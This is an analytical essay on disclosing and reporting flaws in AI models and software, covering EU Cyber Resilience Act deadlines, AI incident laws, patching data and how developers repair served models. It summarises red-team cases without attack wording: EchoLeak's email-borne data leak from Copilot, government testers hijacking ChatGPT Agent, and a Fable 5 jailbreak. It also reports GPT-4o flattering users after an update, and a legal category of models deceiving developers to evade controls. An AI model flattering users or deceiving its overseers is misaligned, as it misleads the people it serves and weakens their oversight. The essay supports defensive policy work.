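Researchers also need legal protection. Testing a served model's safeguards often means breaking the terms of service, so the developer could close the researcher's account or sue. A safe harbour is the developer's promise not to do either to people who test in good faith and follow certain rules. Longpre and colleagues call such protection essential, but they acknowledge that a reporting system does not settle when researchers are liable.

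A developer's promise binds only that developer, so a researcher who tests the same jailbreak on five companies' models needs five promises. It also cannot override criminal law. If an image model produces sexual images of children, merely possessing the evidence may be a crime. Only one of the 12 systems gave people guidance on this. FLARE-AI asks about such images at the start and directs people reporting them to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the report.

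AI companies can also be stricter about flaws they find in other people's software than about flaws reported in their own. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets the rules for flaws the company finds in other people's software. Reports about Anthropic's own systems generally come under a separate policy, so the new 30-day deadline in the first policy does not automatically apply to a flaw in Claude. To be consistent, AI developers would accept the deadlines they set for others, at least for flaws they can fix on their own servers.

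### When secrecy buys time for a fix

Coordinated disclosure assumes that a period of secrecy lets the developer protect users before attackers learn of the flaw. This is at least as plausible for a served model as for installed software, because users have no update to install. Attackers also get no patch to compare with the old version, and can only notice that a particular attack has stopped working.

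However, other people may discover the same jailbreak in the meantime, so the period should be short. Publication can cause problems even after the repair. Stenberg reports that as soon as curl announces a fix, researchers use AI to search for similar mistakes that the fix missed. People could likewise vary a published jailbreak until a version gets past the new filter. Withholding the exact wording of a jailbreak is therefore easier to justify than withholding the details of a repaired error in WinRAR.

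Keeping a flaw secret protects people less when the flaw affects many developers. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on ten companies' models has to find ten contacts, and the companies may classify the problem differently and repair it at different speeds. Publishing after the first repair exposes the other nine companies, but waiting for the last repair lets the slowest company decide how long the public stays uninformed. The companies that dealt with Meltdown had the same difficulty, but they at least agreed that the flaw needed a repair. A coordinator could set a common deadline for AI developers, and FLARE-AI could help the coordinator reach them all.

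If one of the ten models has open weights, repairs may never be complete, because old copies remain in use. Some delay can still be useful, because cloud companies and integrators could add filters or switch models before the details become public. But the developer can warn only those it knows about. Without a commercial agreement, Alibaba might have been able to warn Airbnb only by telling everyone.

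### Whether to publish flaws in open weights

The main argument for publishing a flaw is that only the people running the model can act. An integrator that knows about a prompt injection can stop its assistant from sending email without confirmation, and a new customer can choose a different model. If the finder stays silent, both will rely on a safeguard that does not work. Attackers may already know about the flaw, and it is becoming more common for different people to find the same flaw independently. Publication also pressures the developer to improve its next model.

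The argument against publication is that a flaw in open weights stays useful to attackers for as long as anyone keeps a vulnerable copy. When Project Zero publishes a flaw in a browser, by contrast, the danger declines as users install the update. If the flaw in the weights helps people misuse the model, the potential victims are outsiders who cannot protect themselves by changing a setting. Curl's maintainers accept the risks of openness only for their less serious flaws, and they can release a fix afterwards.

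How a finder should disclose a flaw depends largely on whom it would harm. If the flaw endangers the people who run the model, as a prompt injection does, the finder should generally publish after a short delay and include advice on how to limit the damage. This advice matters more than a working example of the attack. The finder could follow Project Zero's early announcements, naming the affected models and the type of problem but leaving out the technical details. A determined attacker with good AI tools could still rediscover the flaw, but integrators would have time to respond.

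Keeping an ordinary jailbreak of an open-weight model secret protects very little, because people can already get a copy of the model that no longer refuses harmful requests. Publishing the jailbreak therefore does limited harm, and is mainly useful when companies are relying on the model's refusals.

The case for withholding details is strongest when a method gives people a dangerous ability they could not easily get otherwise, such as a cheap way to restore knowledge about weapons that the developer had kept out of the training data. Few readers could use the details to protect anyone, and those who wanted to misuse them could do so on every existing copy of the model. The finder should tell the developer and the relevant authorities, and may be right never to publish the method. The public could still learn that the safeguard had failed, which would at least stop other developers from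 relying on it for their next release.

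## Reporting exploited flaws to authorities

Once attackers are using a flaw, there is less reason to keep it secret while the developer repairs it. Other potential victims need a warning, and an authority that hears from many companies may recognise a campaign that each company sees only in part. Article 14 of the CRA therefore requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, meaning those that a malicious actor has used without the system owner's permission. They must also report severe security incidents. These duties already apply, but the fines for breaching them do not yet.

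### What manufacturers must report, and when

A manufacturer files each report on a single online platform, which sends it to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT). This is normally the CSIRT in the country where the manufacturer makes most of its decisions about product security. If the manufacturer has no establishment, representative, importer or distributor in the EU, the report goes to the CSIRT in the country with the most users. This last rule could apply to a foreign AI developer that offers an app directly to Europeans.

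Suppose an attacker uses a prompt injection to make an email assistant forward private messages, and the assistant's manufacturer learns of it at noon on Tuesday. Under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturer must send an early warning by noon on Wednesday. The warning can be very short but should list the EU countries where the manufacturer knows the product is available. By noon on Friday, the manufacturer must describe the general nature of the flaw and the attack, what it has done about them and what users can do. It must also indicate how sensitive it considers this information.

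The final report is due 14 days after a repair or another protective measure becomes available. If the manufacturer releases an update on 1 February, it has until 15 February to report how severe the flaw was, what it knows about the attacker and how the update works. If no measure ever becomes available, as could easily happen with a flaw in open weights, the final report is never due. The national team can still ask for interim reports.

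Severe incidents have the same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines, but the final report is due one month after the 72-hour report, whether or not there is a remedy. An incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions, or if it could lead to malicious code running in the product or on a user's network. For example, a break-in at a manufacturer's update server could qualify even if the product itself has no flaw. Secretly altering the weights of a model inside a product would plausibly qualify too.

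The manufacturer must also tell the affected users, and where appropriate all users, about the problem and how to protect themselves. The Act does not set a deadline in hours for this. If the manufacturer takes too long, the national team can inform users itself.

### When a manufacturer is "aware"

All of these deadlines depend on when the manufacturer becomes aware of the exploitation. The law firm Jones Day (2026) explains that the European Commission's July guidance treats a manufacturer as aware once an initial assessment has given it a reasonable degree of certainty. If a customer complains on Monday and the manufacturer confirms the attack on Tuesday, the 24 hours start on Tuesday.

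A manufacturer may learn of an attack from customers, security researchers, government agencies or its own monitoring. Article 14 does not require it to monitor anything, so a company that avoids looking for attacks could have less to report. The Act limits this advantage somewhat by letting anyone report an exploited vulnerability to a national team, which must then inform the manufacturer without undue delay.

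The reporting duty continues after the support period ends, because Article 14 does not limit it to that period as Article 13 limits the handling duties. A manufacturer may no longer have the tools or staff to investigate an attack on a very old program, but it must still report what it knows. If the CRA treats an AI developer as a manufacturer, the developer would still have this duty after retiring a model.

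If attackers have exploited a component's flaw in a finished product, the product's manufacturer must report it. The component's maker must report it too, but only if it placed the component on the market. If attackers exploited the same weakness in ten products built on one open-weight model, authorities could therefore receive ten reports from integrators and none from the model's developer. The authorities would be better placed than any integrator to notice the common cause, provided that the reports named the model.

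### The reporting platform's first months

The platform opened on 11 September 2026. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated on 15 October, gives no figures on how many reports manufacturers have sent or how quickly. ENISA must produce a report on trends every two years, and the first is due by September 2028. It is therefore too early to tell whether the reports help authorities stop attacks.

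The known problems are mostly practical. The platform works only in English, and companies cannot connect their own systems to it, so somebody has to enter each report by hand. If a manufacturer chooses the wrong national team, the report may be invalid and the manufacturer has to resubmit it. A company's representative can file up to 20 reports before the national team has verified their connection to the company. This avoids delays in an emergency, but authorities may receive reports from people whose role nobody has checked.

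The countdown to the second report is also wrong in some cases, because it runs for 48 hours from when the manufacturer submits the early warning. If a company sends its warning two hours after becoming aware, the platform will mark its next report as overdue 50 hours after awareness, although the law allows 72. ENISA plans to count from the time of awareness instead. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the platform did not record that time for exploited vulnerabilities at launch, which would make it harder for an authority to check whether a company had met the 24-hour deadline.

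If the platform is unavailable, manufacturers should file the report when it returns, though they can contact their national team directly in urgent cases. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre accepts reports at an emergency email address, but only when ENISA has officially declared the platform offline.

The Act lets anyone voluntarily report vulnerabilities, threats and near misses, but the platform does not yet accept these reports, so outsiders have to contact a national team. Open-source software stewards do not have to report until 11 December 2027.

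### A target for attackers and spies

Manufacturers often have to report a flaw before they can fix it. *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (cyberresilienceact.eu, 2026) points out that the reporting platform will therefore hold a constantly updated list of dangerous, unfixed flaws, which would be extremely valuable to an attacker.

Several dozen security experts raised this objection in an open letter in October 2023, while the law was still a draft. They warned that many government agencies would gain access to information about unpatched vulnerabilities, which hackers could steal and intelligence services could use for surveillance. They also feared that researchers would become less willing to report flaws to companies. They wanted a ban on using the reports for intelligence or offensive purposes, and a reporting period that started only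 once a fix was available.

The case for early reporting is that at least one attacker already knows about the flaw. Waiting for a fix would leave the authorities unable to warn hospitals or power companies during the most dangerous period. Even the 72-hour report requires only general information about the flaw and how attackers exploit it. But a general description can still help a skilled attacker find the flaw, especially if the attacker has good AI tools.

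Lawmakers kept the 24-hour deadline and addressed the risk by allowing authorities to delay sharing. The national team that receives a report normally passes it without delay to the teams in other countries where the product is available. Under Article 16, it can wait in exceptional circumstances, for as long as is strictly necessary. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) specifies when this is allowed. If the content of the report is the concern, the danger of sharing it must outweigh the benefit, and restrictions on how recipients handle it must be insufficient. At least one of these conditions must also apply:

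- the manufacturer expects to provide a fix or other effective protection within 72 hours
- the report contains enough information for someone to create an attack
- the other teams can protect people with only part of the information
- the national team is acting as an intermediary in a coordinated disclosure that is still under way.

A team can also withhold a report from one country if it has good reason to doubt that the team there can keep the report confidential, for instance after a hack. If the platform may be compromised, the team can stop sharing reports through it until ENISA has restored its security.

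ENISA normally gets the whole report immediately, and the delegated regulation does not change that. Article 16 restricts ENISA's access only in particularly exceptional circumstances, such as when the manufacturer indicates that sharing the report further would create an imminent high risk. In those cases, ENISA at first learns only which product is affected and the general nature of the attack.

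These rules protect against theft better than against misuse by governments. They reduce the number of places from which a hacker could steal a report, but the first national team always receives it. Article 16 does not include the ban on intelligence use that the experts wanted. For flaws without a remedy, it requires strict security and need-to-know sharing, which offers some protection but depends on governments following their own procedures.

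A similar register of AI jailbreaks would be harder to keep safe. A report about WinRAR can describe the affected function without supplying a working attack, but the wording of a jailbreak may be the entire attack, and anyone can copy it. This would often justify a delay under the second condition in the list. A reporting system for AI could also have developers describe the type of jailbreak and its effects, and leave out the exact wording unless an authority needed to test it.

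### What AI laws require

Several laws require AI developers to report incidents, but mostly after a model has contributed to serious harm. Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are broadly the most capable ones. The accompanying voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for developers that sign it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to follow California's law more closely, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

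| Law | What must be reported | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRA, exploited vulnerabilities | A weakness in a product that a malicious actor has used | 24 hours after becoming aware | National response team and ENISA |
| CRA, severe incidents | An event that harms or could harm the protection of important data or functions, or that could introduce malicious code | 24 hours after becoming aware | National response team and ENISA |
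| EU AI Act and code of practice | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law; under the code, also serious cybersecurity breaches, such as theft of weights | "Without undue delay" under the Act; under the code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for most other harm | The European Commission's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
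| California's SB 53 | Death or injury caused by stolen or altered weights or by loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls and so greatly increases such a risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, an appropriate authority such as the police |
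| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

The thresholds for reporting matter more than the deadlines. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A jailbreak that criminals use every day may fall far below this threshold. The EU AI Act covers less extreme harm, including a single death, but in most cases it still requires a report only after harm occurs. Under the CRA, an attacker's use of a vulnerability is enough to require a report, so authorities can act before the damage spreads. But an ordinary jailbreak is probably not a vulnerability under the CRA. A developer could therefore know that thousands of people were using a dangerous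 jailbreak and have no clear duty to report it to any authority.

Requiring a report for every jailbreak would be impractical, because people try them constantly, often out of curiosity, and an authority could not read millions of reports. A threshold based on how dangerous the help a jailbreak provides is would be more useful than requiring a report only after someone dies, but it would need an agreed severity scale, which developers do not yet have.

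### What developers can observe

The developer of a served model can keep records of what users ask and how the model answers. It can use them to search for other accounts that used the same jailbreak and to check whether the model gave dangerous help. But it has to keep the records long enough and have software or staff to detect the abuse. When customers use the model through a cloud company such as Amazon, the developer may not receive the records at all.

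Even complete records show only what happened in the conversation. A developer may see that someone asked for help breaking into a network, but not whether they did it or whether anyone was hurt. AI laws that require a report only after serious harm therefore depend on facts the developer may not have. A duty to report the misuse itself would depend more on what the developer can see, and compliance would be easier to check afterwards.

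Once people download a model's weights, the developer receives no data about how they use them. The developer may know how often people have downloaded the model from Hugging Face, but not who runs it, whether they have altered it or what they ask it to do. It learns about abuse, if at all, from victims, police, security companies or journalists. For example, the security company GreyNoise counted the victims of the August 2026 attacks on print-management software, which one person carried out with an open-weight model.

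The EU's code of practice partly addresses this. Under the code, developers are expected to look beyond their own records, for example at police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other companies a way to report incidents. This is more demanding than Article 14 of the CRA, under which a manufacturer need only report what it happens to find out. Gathering outside reports is also one of the few monitoring duties that developers of open-weight models can perform.

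Integrators can often see much more than the developer who released the weights. A company that runs a customised open-weight model for its customers can keep the same records as the developer of a served model. But someone who runs the weights at home to commit a crime will not report it.

### One attack with two models

Suppose a criminal jailbreaks a model, has it write ransomware, and uses the ransomware to lock a hospital's computers. The hospital cannot read its patient records for a week, and one patient dies because treatment comes too late. The model is capable enough for the EU and US laws to cover it, and its developer has signed the code of practice.

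If the developer serves the model, its monitoring software might flag the conversation on Monday. An employee reads it on Tuesday, closes the account, adds a filter against the jailbreak and finds six other accounts that used similar wording. If the criminal named the hospital, the developer can warn it. At this point none of the laws in the table clearly requires a report, because nobody has been harmed and the jailbreak is probably not a vulnerability under the CRA.

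But the criminal already has the software and attacks the hospital on Thursday. The following week the developer reads about the attack and the patient's death, and matches the details to its records. Under the code of practice, it then has ten days to report its model's involvement in the death to the AI Office. The developer can explain how the jailbreak worked, what the model contributed and what the company has changed since. The case probably falls outside the laws of California and New York, because one death is far below their threshold for a catastrophe.

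The attack could still lead to a CRA report, but from a different company. If the criminal broke in through an unknown vulnerability in the hospital's file-sharing program, that program's manufacturer would have to report it within 24 hours of learning about it. The report would help other hospitals protect their networks, but it probably wouldn't mention the AI model, because the manufacturer would have no reason to know about it.

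If the criminal runs downloaded weights instead, the developer cannot flag the conversation or close an account. The first sign is the attack itself, and nothing about it shows that AI was involved. Five months later, police seize the criminal's computer and find the model on it. The model is a derivative from which a stranger had removed the refusals, so the criminal did not need a jailbreak. If the police tell the original developer, its ten days to report start then. It can report the model's name and repeat what the police have found, but it cannot identify other people who use the same derivative or warn their victims.

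The ten-day deadline is the same in both cases, but the second report arrives almost half a year later and contains little the authorities do not already know. A shorter deadline would not help, because the delay comes before the developer knows anything. For open weights, authorities would learn more from the people who encounter the abuse, such as victims, police and security companies. California's law provides for both developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents, though this hospital's case would probably be too small to count as one.

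## Whether available updates get installed

An update protects a device only after someone installs it, so a copy of WinRAR stays vulnerable until its owner installs the fixed version. The CRA requires manufacturers to issue updates but does not require users to install them.

### How fast organisations patch

The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual study by the American telecommunications company Verizon, tracks how organisations patch vulnerabilities that CISA lists as already exploited by attackers. Organisations have the most reason to fix these flaws, but in 2025 they fully fixed only 26% of them, compared with 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The sample contained more than 13,000 organisations, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*, and the median number of such flaws an organisation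 had to patch rose from 11 to 16.

These delays give attackers more time to exploit vulnerabilities. Exploiting them is now the most common way into an organisation's systems. It accounts for 31% of the breaches in which Verizon knows how the attacker got in, up from 20% a year earlier.

*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes in more detail the more than one billion patching records that the security company Qualys supplied to Verizon. Qualys counts one flaw on a thousand machines as a thousand instances. In 2025, 35% of instances were still open 28 days after CISA added the flaw to its catalogue, up from 27% in 2024. About 9%, or roughly 47 million instances, had no prospect of repair in the near term.

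Abbasi also gives a median of nine days from detecting a flaw to closing it, compared with Verizon's 43. The two figures probably measure different things, since Verizon's is for full resolution. A company might patch half of its machines within nine days and still need six weeks to reach the last laptop. Moody's median for exploited flaws is longer still, at 87 days. A median patching time is therefore hard to interpret without knowing when the measurement starts and ends.

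Organisations do not seem to be making less effort. Abbasi reports that they closed more instances in 2025 than in any earlier year, but the total in Qualys's data had grown from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Some organisations patch likely targets before CISA lists them, and in 2025 they dealt with 63.7 million instances this way, 30% more than the year before but a smaller share of the total. Part of the growth in the total may come from Qualys scanning more machines, but Verizon's count for the median organisation also rose by almost half in a year, so at least some of the extra work is real.

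Verizon suggests that the data may show a natural speed limit for any process that relies on people to assess flaws, approve changes and schedule them. Qualys concludes that organisations should automate more of this work. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its data support it. Verizon's data end in November 2025, before AI tools produced this year's surge in vulnerability reports, so the pressure on these processes has probably increased since.

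All these figures describe organisations, and home users could install updates faster or slower. A home browser that updates itself may be safe within days, while a company may test the same update for weeks. But few home users check their installed programs against CISA's catalogue, so a program like WinRAR can stay out of date for years.

### A simple model of exposure

Suppose that a share *n* of users never install an update. The rest install it with a half-life of *h*, which means that half of those still waiting install it in each period of that length. After a time *t*, the share of users still exposed is:

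n + (1 − n) × 2^(−t/h)

Suppose *n* is 10% and *h* is 30 days. After 90 days, or three half-lives, one eighth of the 90% who will eventually update have not yet done so. That is about 11% of all users. Adding the 10% who never update brings the share still exposed to about 21%.

The table varies these numbers, which are all illustrative.

| Time since the update | n = 10%, h = 30 days | n = 10%, h = 15 days | n = 5%, h = 30 days | n = 10%, h = 1 day |
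|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 94% | 88% | 94% | 21% |
| 30 days | 55% | 33% | 53% | 10% |
| 90 days | 21% | 11% | 17% | 10% |
| 1 year | 10% | 10% | 5% | 10% |

The most useful improvement depends on when the attack comes. If it comes within three days, Rapid7's average for serious flaws, cutting the half-life from 30 days to 15 helps very little, and users are much safer only if most of them update within a day or two. If it comes after a year, update speed no longer matters, because the only users still unprotected are those who never update.

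The model is also relevant to how long a finder should wait before publishing details. If the half-life is 30 days, more than half of users would still be exposed when Anthropic's planned 30-day wait ends.

Qualys's figures give a rough idea of realistic values for organisations. If *n* is the 9% of instances with no prospect of repair, then 35% still open after 28 days implies a half-life of a little over two weeks. This does not test the model, because a model with two unknowns can always fit two measurements. The half-life is also unlikely to be constant, since keen users update within hours and the last ones take months. An exposed machine may never be attacked, or may have other protection.

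### What gets updates installed

Automatic updates help with both parts of the formula, because they shorten the wait and reach people who would never have updated by themselves. Annex I of the CRA requires them where applicable, turned on by default and installed within an appropriate time. Users must be able to opt out easily, be told about available updates, and be able to postpone them temporarily. Under the recitals, products should also let users approve the download and installation as a final step.

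App stores offer smaller developers a similar channel. A phone can check the store for new versions of all its apps, so developers do not have to build their own update systems and users do not have to hear about every fix. But the store may review an update before releasing it, which delays the update and gives the store's operator some power over what reaches users.

A downloaded patch may have no effect at first, because a running program keeps using the old code until it restarts. Many people leave a browser or computer running for weeks. Forcing a restart solves this, but it can destroy unsaved work or interrupt a presentation. Letting people postpone the restart a few times, but not forever, is a reasonable compromise for most home computers.

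Organisations may respond better to official deadlines. If an authority orders the bodies it supervises to fix a flaw by a certain date, their security staff can point to the order when colleagues want to put off the work. But a deadline does not provide the staff to do it. Abbasi writes that three years of additional tools and pressure from mandates have not made patching faster overall. Deadlines may still help the organisations they bind, since Qualys's figures presumably include many organisations that had no deadline.

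The first of two main objections to automatic updates is that they can break things. An update may conflict with other software or contain a new error, and an automatic channel distributes a bad update as quickly as a good one. Google limits the damage by rolling out Chrome updates over days or weeks, so it can stop if the first users report problems. But users who get the update last stay exposed for longer, while attackers can already study the patch.

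The other objection is that whoever runs the update channel can change a product after people have bought it, including in ways buyers dislike. If attackers take over the channel, they can send malicious code to every customer. Separating security updates from new features, as the CRA requires where feasible, addresses part of the objection. The right to opt out addresses more of it but leaves some devices unpatched.

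For home users, the case for automatic updates is stronger than either objection, since very few of them would test an update before installing it. Factory operators have a better reason to wait, because an unexpected restart could stop production. The CRA also makes this distinction, as its rules on automatic updates do not apply where users would not reasonably expect them, such as in professional networks and especially in critical or industrial settings.

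The CRA also exempts products mainly intended as components of other products. If a licensed AI model counts as such a product, its developer would not have to replace it automatically inside another company's appliance. This seems sensible, because that company needs to test a new version first, but the appliance's users then have to wait for both companies to act.

### Who is responsible for a missing update

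Three EU laws deal with updates that never reach a device, and each covers a different issue. The CRA governs whether the product may be sold. Article 6 requires it to meet the security requirements on the assumption that, where applicable, "the necessary security updates have been installed". A camera therefore does not breach the CRA merely because its owner ignored a patch, but a manufacturer that made patches needlessly hard to install could breach Annex I.

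The Digital Content Directive covers contracts between consumers and the traders who supply them with apps, files or online services. Under Article 8, *Objective requirements for conformity*, the trader must tell the consumer about necessary updates, including security updates, and supply them. These duties last for the length of the contract for a subscription, or as long as the consumer may reasonably expect for a single purchase. Because the directive covers digital services as well as downloads, it probably applies to a paid chatbot that falls outside the CRA.

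If the consumer does not install an update within a reasonable time, the trader is not liable for problems that result solely from its absence. This applies only if the trader told the consumer that the update existed and what could happen without it, and if poor installation instructions did not cause the failure to install it. A trader that only posts a new version on its website would probably not meet the first condition. The consumer is not required to install the update. The law firm reuschlaw's *Update requirement for goods with digital content* makes the same point about physical goods that contain software.

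The third law is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive. It makes manufacturers pay compensation for certain damage caused by defective products, even if they were not at fault, and it expressly covers software. The damage can be an injury, harm to private property or the loss of private data. Free and open-source software is exempt if its supplier develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity.

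A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. It loses this defence if the defect is a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe and this was within its control. A manufacturer has control if, among other things, it can supply updates itself or through someone else. This exception would clearly apply to an AI developer that serves its own model, if a court treated the model as a product or part of one.

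The recitals, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, treat installation by the owner as outside the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer should therefore not be liable for a missing update if it supplied the update and the owner failed to install it. Compensation can also be reduced or refused if the injured person negligently ignored an update that would have prevented the damage. But the manufacturer cannot reduce its liability by blaming the hacker who exploited the flaw.

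Suppose a hacker breaks into an internet-connected heating controller in winter and turns the heating off. The pipes freeze and burst, and water ruins the owner's furniture. If the manufacturer could have supplied an update but did not, it is probably liable. If it supplied one but the owner had switched off automatic updates and ignored several clear warnings, the owner may get little or no compensation.

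The water also damages the flat below, whose tenant had no update to install. According to the recitals, the manufacturer should not be liable for the missing update, because installing it was beyond the manufacturer's control. But the tenant could argue that the controller was defective when it was sold, because the flaw was already in its code. If that argument succeeded, the manufacturer could not reduce its liability by pointing to the owner's carelessness, because the directive does not allow reductions for the acts or omissions of third parties. It might still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the flaw with the knowledge available at the time. Courts will have to decide how these rules apply together, which matters for AI because many victims of misuse are outsiders like the tenant.

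Liability may also last longer than support. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, while the CRA's minimum support period is generally five years. The Product Liability Directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates, but a manufacturer that stops providing them may still have to pay for damage that results. In the earlier example of a camera whose support ends in February 2033, an attacker might use the flaw found that April to erase the owner's private recordings, and the owner could try to claim compensation until 2038. A court would consider how much safety people could expect, and a clearly stated end date for support would help the manufacturer.

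A breach of the CRA could also make it easier to win compensation. If a claimant shows that a product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the damage in question, the court presumes that the product was defective, although the manufacturer may still try to disprove this.

No court has tested any of this. The Product Liability Directive applies only to products that go on the market after 8 December 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 directive. Member states have until 9 December to write the new rules into national law. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reported on 1 December that Germany's new law would cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December. Where a country is late, people will generally have to wait for its national law before they can use the new rules against a private company.

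### Why users accept updates

Automatic updates, reminders and reduced compensation all depend on most users wanting the update, or at least not minding it. That is a fair assumption for most software, including WinRAR, which is why the right to opt out does limited harm. It is somewhat weaker for a hacked camera used to attack strangers' websites, because the owner may not notice anything wrong. But even that owner gains nothing by refusing the patch, unlike someone who keeps an old AI model because its safeguards are easy to remove.

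## Repairing a model that the developer serves

When a developer repairs a served model, everyone's next request goes to the repaired version, even if they preferred the old one. The CRA does not cover a model that people use only through a website, so most of these repairs are voluntary. But they give a good idea of how fast developers can work when they control every copy, and of the problems that remain once installation is easy.

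### The available repairs

A developer can often repair an AI product without changing the model's weights. Editing the standing instructions is simplest, because an employee can rewrite a few sentences and the model receives them with the next request. The developer can also restore an earlier version of the model, if it has one without the flaw. A filter takes longer, since the developer has to collect examples of harmful and harmless requests, train the filter on them and test it. Training the main model further is probably slowest, because it can affect every answer and the developer has to recheck answers of all kinds.

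Other measures leave the flaw in place but limit the harm. The developer can switch off a feature, such as an assistant's ability to send email, or pass requests about a dangerous subject to a weaker model. It can also ban people who exploit the flaw or, as a last resort, withdraw the model.

### A flattering update

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. In training this version, OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes probably weakened the main training signal, which had kept flattery in check. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

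By Sunday, user feedback and OpenAI's monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI rewrote the standing instructions to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. The Decoder (2025) reports that free users had the old version back overnight and that paying users were due to get it later on Tuesday. The repair took about two days and reached all users, whereas with installed software some users always remain unpatched.

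The repair was fairly easy because OpenAI could roll back to a better version that it had been running less than a week earlier. A rollback doesn't help against a weakness that every version shares, and many jailbreaks probably exploit such weaknesses. It also removes any benefits of the update, which was meant to make better use of memory and more recent data.

Finding the flaw was harder than fixing it. OpenAI's automated tests had given good results, and the small group of users who tried the update early liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It has since called this the wrong decision and promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release.

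Users' approval of the update complicates the comparison with software, where makers can assume that most customers want a flaw fixed. Some users evidently enjoyed this flaw, but OpenAI could fix it for them anyway because they had no copy of the model to keep.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that works with a company's emails and documents. In January 2025 the firm Aim Security told Microsoft that an attacker could make Copilot leak this data by sending someone a specially worded email. The recipient would not have to click on anything. Windows Central reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw, called EchoLeak, on its servers in May and had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical in an advisory published on 11 June but told customers they did not need to do anything.

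At least 90 days passed between the report and the repair, compared with 27 days for WinRAR. None of that time was spent waiting for customers to install an update, so controlling every copy does not guarantee a fast repair. Customers could not protect themselves in the meantime because they did not know about the flaw.

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. OpenAI generally does not do this for problems on its own servers. The entry, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), is labelled "Exclusively Hosted Service". EchoLeak is classed there as a general injection flaw, so it is probably not included in the catalogue's count of 29 prompt injections.

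heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* describes the notice as being for transparency only. But such a notice has practical uses even when there is nothing to install. A hospital that used Copilot before May 2025 might want to check whether anyone had taken patient data, and companies that make similar assistants can look for the same weakness in their own products.

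### Flaws that government testers found

In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out computer tasks for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that CAISI found two conventional software vulnerabilities but at first thought the product's other protections would stop attackers from using them. CAISI then combined the vulnerabilities with a method of hijacking the AI agent, and the attack worked about half the time. A sophisticated attacker could have controlled the systems the agent could access during a session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day.

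This case is a warning for any risk-based repair duty, like the one in the CRA. A company that assessed the two vulnerabilities without considering the AI agent might reasonably have rated them minor and left them for a later release.

The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May to August 2025 and submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed product settings that had let harmful material avoid its filters, corrected the way it enforced its policies, and trained some of its filters further. The two teams met about once a week, so the institute could attack each new version of the safeguards soon after OpenAI strengthened them.

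Anthropic had US CAISI and UK AISI test its filters. It individually patched some of the weaknesses they found, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). But one jailbreak worked on such a wide range of harmful requests that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack.

Both companies gave the testers far more than an ordinary attacker has, including models without some or all of their safeguards and unpublished details of how the filters worked. OpenAI also turned off account bans. These advantages probably helped the testers find flaws before criminals did, but they make it hard to say how easily an outsider would have found them. NIST (the US agency that includes CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute confirm the collaboration and refer readers to the companies' accounts. Most of the detail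 therefore comes from companies that have an interest in showing their repairs worked.

### A withdrawal in under five hours

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, open only to selected partners. Three days later the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), a software developer, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The script received its last reply at 9:57 p.m. and an error message at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the order.

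The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, getting the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak would probably get the lowest rating on Anthropic's own severity scale, which doesn't count help that attackers can get elsewhere.

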